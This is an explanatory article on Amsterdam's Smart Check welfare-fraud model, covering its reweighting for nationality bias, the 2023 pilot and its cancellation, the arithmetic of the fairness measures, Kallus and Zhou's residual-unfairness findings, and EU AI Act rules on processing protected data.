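Amsterdam tried reweighting on people applying for welfare, whereas researchers usually test it on stored records. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which applications to investigate. It ran the model on live applications for a few months in 2023 and then abandoned it.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project with the city's help and published their findings in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and gave them the totals for each group. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, so the figures are approximate.

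### What Smart Check predicted

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may stop during an investigation. A city official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

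The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It also wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

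Smart Check used 15 features, including income, assets, earlier benefits, housing and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

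The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged case deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label, "investigation-worthy", recorded a judgement by city staff, and the city admitted the label was open to interpretation. The people in these records were also a selected group. More than half had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

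A rough calculation shows how much this mismatch could inflate a score. Suppose that half the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7% of everyday applications, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. As in the clinic example with missing people, the odds implied by a score must then be multiplied by a constant factor, here about 0.075. A score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9% that the application deserved investigation. To flag only people with a real chance above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

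### Sharing out the wrongful flags

The city judged fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because unjustified investigations are harmful and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It also considered comparing the share of flags that were wrong, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

Lighthouse published these figures for the first model:

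| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but by the false positive rate they were 70% more likely. The two measures diverge because the recorded base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this sample deserved investigation. The city's measure includes these people in the denominator even though they can't be wrongly flagged. This makes a group with a high base rate look better treated than it is. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the city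 would call the result fair, but the false positive rates would be 28% and 37%.

The measure does have the practical advantage that the city can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged. A false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applicants had nothing wrong with their applications, and investigators never check most of them.

The city first tested the model in May 2022. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern, with Dutch nationals and women wrongly flagged more often.

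### The correction and the pilot

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among applicants without the label, it gave Western applicants less weight and non-Western applicants more. Kamiran and Calders's formula would shift the weights in the same directions. Such weights even out the recorded labels between the groups but do not guarantee an even share of wrongful flags, so the city had to test whether the change had worked.

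In testing after reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

Reweighting widened other gaps, including one between full-time parents and people without children. The parents already had a higher false positive rate in the first model. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the weights could affect non-Western applicants only through the 15 features, and this also affected everyone else with similar features. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants in general might still leave migrant women worse off.

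In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, which were about as likely to be justified as those started by caseworkers.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account of the model's performance. It reports that the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, nobody could compare the two on the same applications, and the result would depend on which earlier period served as the baseline.

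In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that continuing would have been very hard to justify if the model turned out to be heavily biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The council backed the alderman in April 2024. By then the project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

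The process was still not neutral after Amsterdam stopped using the model, because applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city's analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the bias changed direction

Lighthouse concludes that the pilot's cut-off was too low. That fits the calculation above and would explain the extra investigations, but it explains the change in who was wrongly flagged less well. A lower cut-off does tilt the city's measure against the group with the lower base rate. If the model flagged everybody, the share of each group wrongly flagged would be the share with nothing to investigate. But with base rates of, say, 6% and 8%, those shares would be 94% and 92%, so this effect alone could not produce a gap of 22%.

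Chance may have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would appear by chance in only about one pilot in 30. De Koning's extra year would have brought several thousand more applications and roughly halved the margin of error.

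The labels may also explain why the model appeared biased against Dutch nationals. During the pilot, city employees decided whether each flagged application deserved investigation. If they were more lenient with Dutch applicants, they would have counted more of the flags on those applicants as mistakes, which would have made the model look biased against them. The training labels could reflect the same leniency. It is impossible to tell from the pilot data whether the bias was in the model or in the reviewers' decisions.

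In a 2024 letter to the council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a part. This could help, but as with US tax audits, random selection would not help much if reviewers still applied a loose standard differently to different people.

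The applicants may also have differed. The first model's figures come from a sample in which about half the people deserved investigation, so it was almost certainly not typical of ordinary applications. If the city approved the reweighted model on a similar sample, equal shares in that sample were weak evidence of what would happen once the model scored everyone who applied.

### Fair on file, unfair in the city

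Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, found that a classifier adjusted to be fair on selected records can still be unfair when used on a whole population. The group that the earlier selection treated more harshly can remain at a disadvantage, even if every label is correct and every risk estimate is accurate.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants who have done nothing wrong. In each group, 200 have files that look suspicious and 800 have files that look ordinary. Caseworkers investigated all the suspicious-looking files. They trusted most of the people with ordinary-looking files in group A but few of those in group B.

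| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-looking, investigated | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Ordinary-looking, investigated | 200 of 800 | 600 of 800 |
| Wrongly flagged on file, if the model flags every suspicious-looking applicant | 200/400 = 50% | 200/800 = 25% |
| Wrongly flagged in the whole group | 200/1,000 = 20% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

The model treats the groups identically but looks biased against group A in the records. To equalise the recorded rates at 25%, a developer could have it flag only half of group A's suspicious-looking applicants. The model would then wrongly flag 10% of all blameless people in group A and 20% of those in group B, the group that caseworkers already distrusted.

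The size of the disparity follows from how far each group's recorded rate is from its real one:

B's real rate − A's real rate = (A's recorded rate − A's real rate) − (B's recorded rate − B's real rate)

Here that is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. Even if the recorded rate is too high in both groups, as it is here, the adjusted model will still be unfair if the error is larger in group A. Kallus and Zhou call the underlying cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". They simulated a loan market in which the records covered only approved applicants, and adjusted classifiers to accept the same share of creditworthy people on file from each group. At every share from 58% to 95%, the classifier was too harsh on the disadvantaged group when measured across all applicants.

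They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians they considered suspicious. They trained a model on the stops to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, then set its cut-offs so that it targeted 11% of the innocent people of each race in the data. To estimate these rates for the whole city, they weighted the stops to match the racial makeup of each police precinct's residents.

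| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Among people stopped | Estimated for the whole city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Requiring equalized odds reduced the differences but did not remove them. The city-wide estimates then ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

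These estimates assume that residents of a given race and precinct resemble the people of that race whom police stopped there, even in the reasons for suspicion that officers wrote down. Most residents never give an officer such reasons, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is in New York.

The errors in Amsterdam's pilot went in the predicted direction. The reweighted model more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This match is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because the pilot was small and the city used a different fairness measure.

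The weighting that Kallus and Zhou used to estimate city-wide rates can also guide the correction. In the example, each investigated person with an ordinary-looking file would count as four people in group A and as one and a third in group B. The recorded rates would then both be 20%, and the developer would see that the model needed no adjustment. Amsterdam was well placed to try this because everyone who wants welfare has to send in an application, whether or not they are investigated. But the method fails if caseworkers acted on something that isn't in the file, such as a tip or an impression from a meeting.

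### Does fixing one gap have to widen another?

After reweighting, the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse calls this "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute are weaker than that. They show that certain measures cannot all be equal, but they do not rule out several unequal measures moving closer together. Lighthouse's own figures for the first model are enough to construct a simple counterexample.

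Suppose the city had cancelled a random 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants:

- The share wrongly flagged would fall from 17.7% to 13.7%, exactly the Dutch figure.
- The share flagged would fall from 53% to 41%, closer to the Dutch figure of 35%.
- The false positive rate would fall from 44% to 34%, closer to the Dutch figure of 26%.
- The share of flags that were wrong would stay at 33%, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion.

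Three gaps shrink and the fourth doesn't change. This would still be a poor policy, because the city would miss about 80 more cases that deserved investigation for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and it would treat people with identical files differently based on their nationality. But the example shows that the gap widened because of the particular correction Amsterdam chose. Better features could narrow several gaps without these problems.

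Some of the measures are also compatible. The city's measure, the share of a group that is wrongly flagged, equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If two groups match on both of those, they also match on the city's measure, whatever their base rates. If their base rates differ, their false positive rates would then have to differ.

No theorem implies that the result had to be worse for parents, though Lighthouse also describes this as part of an unavoidable trade-off between groups. The city never tested for bias against parents, so it had no reason to look for weights that would avoid it.

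### The law on using protected characteristics

Smart Check did not use nationality to score anyone, but the city needed each person's nationality to set the weights and test the result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not nationality or sex, so Amsterdam could use those two more easily. According to Groot Wassink's letter, the city does not ask welfare applicants about their ethnic origin or religion, or record either. It therefore had no comparable way to check for bias on those grounds, and a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents counted simply as Dutch.

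The EU's AI Act now has a broader rule on this. The original Act allowed providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to add Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

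The law firm summary DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. They may rely on it for biases likely to affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. EU data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to allow such processing only where it is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that test. For providers of high-risk systems, the conditions include the following:

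- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider uses strong security, such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Article 4a does not create a general duty to look for bias. The Act's main obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as access to essential services do not apply until 2 December 2027. Those obligations would probably cover a tool like Smart Check.

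The deletion rule could be awkward in a case like Amsterdam's. Testing suggested that the city had corrected the bias by nationality, but the problem reappeared in the pilot. A city correcting for ethnic origin would need to keep the data for live monitoring, or collect them again, and justify doing so. Even with permission to use such data, a city without records of ethnic origin would have to ask applicants for theirs or estimate it, as Elzayn and colleagues estimated race for US taxpayers.

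The US has no general equivalent of Article 4a, and its rules vary by sector. Outside mortgage lending, federal credit rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except for some internal compliance tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting hiring test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Whether reweighting a model's training data counts as such an adjustment is unsettled. The Pulitzer Center reports that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's non-binding blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had encouraged work on fair systems.
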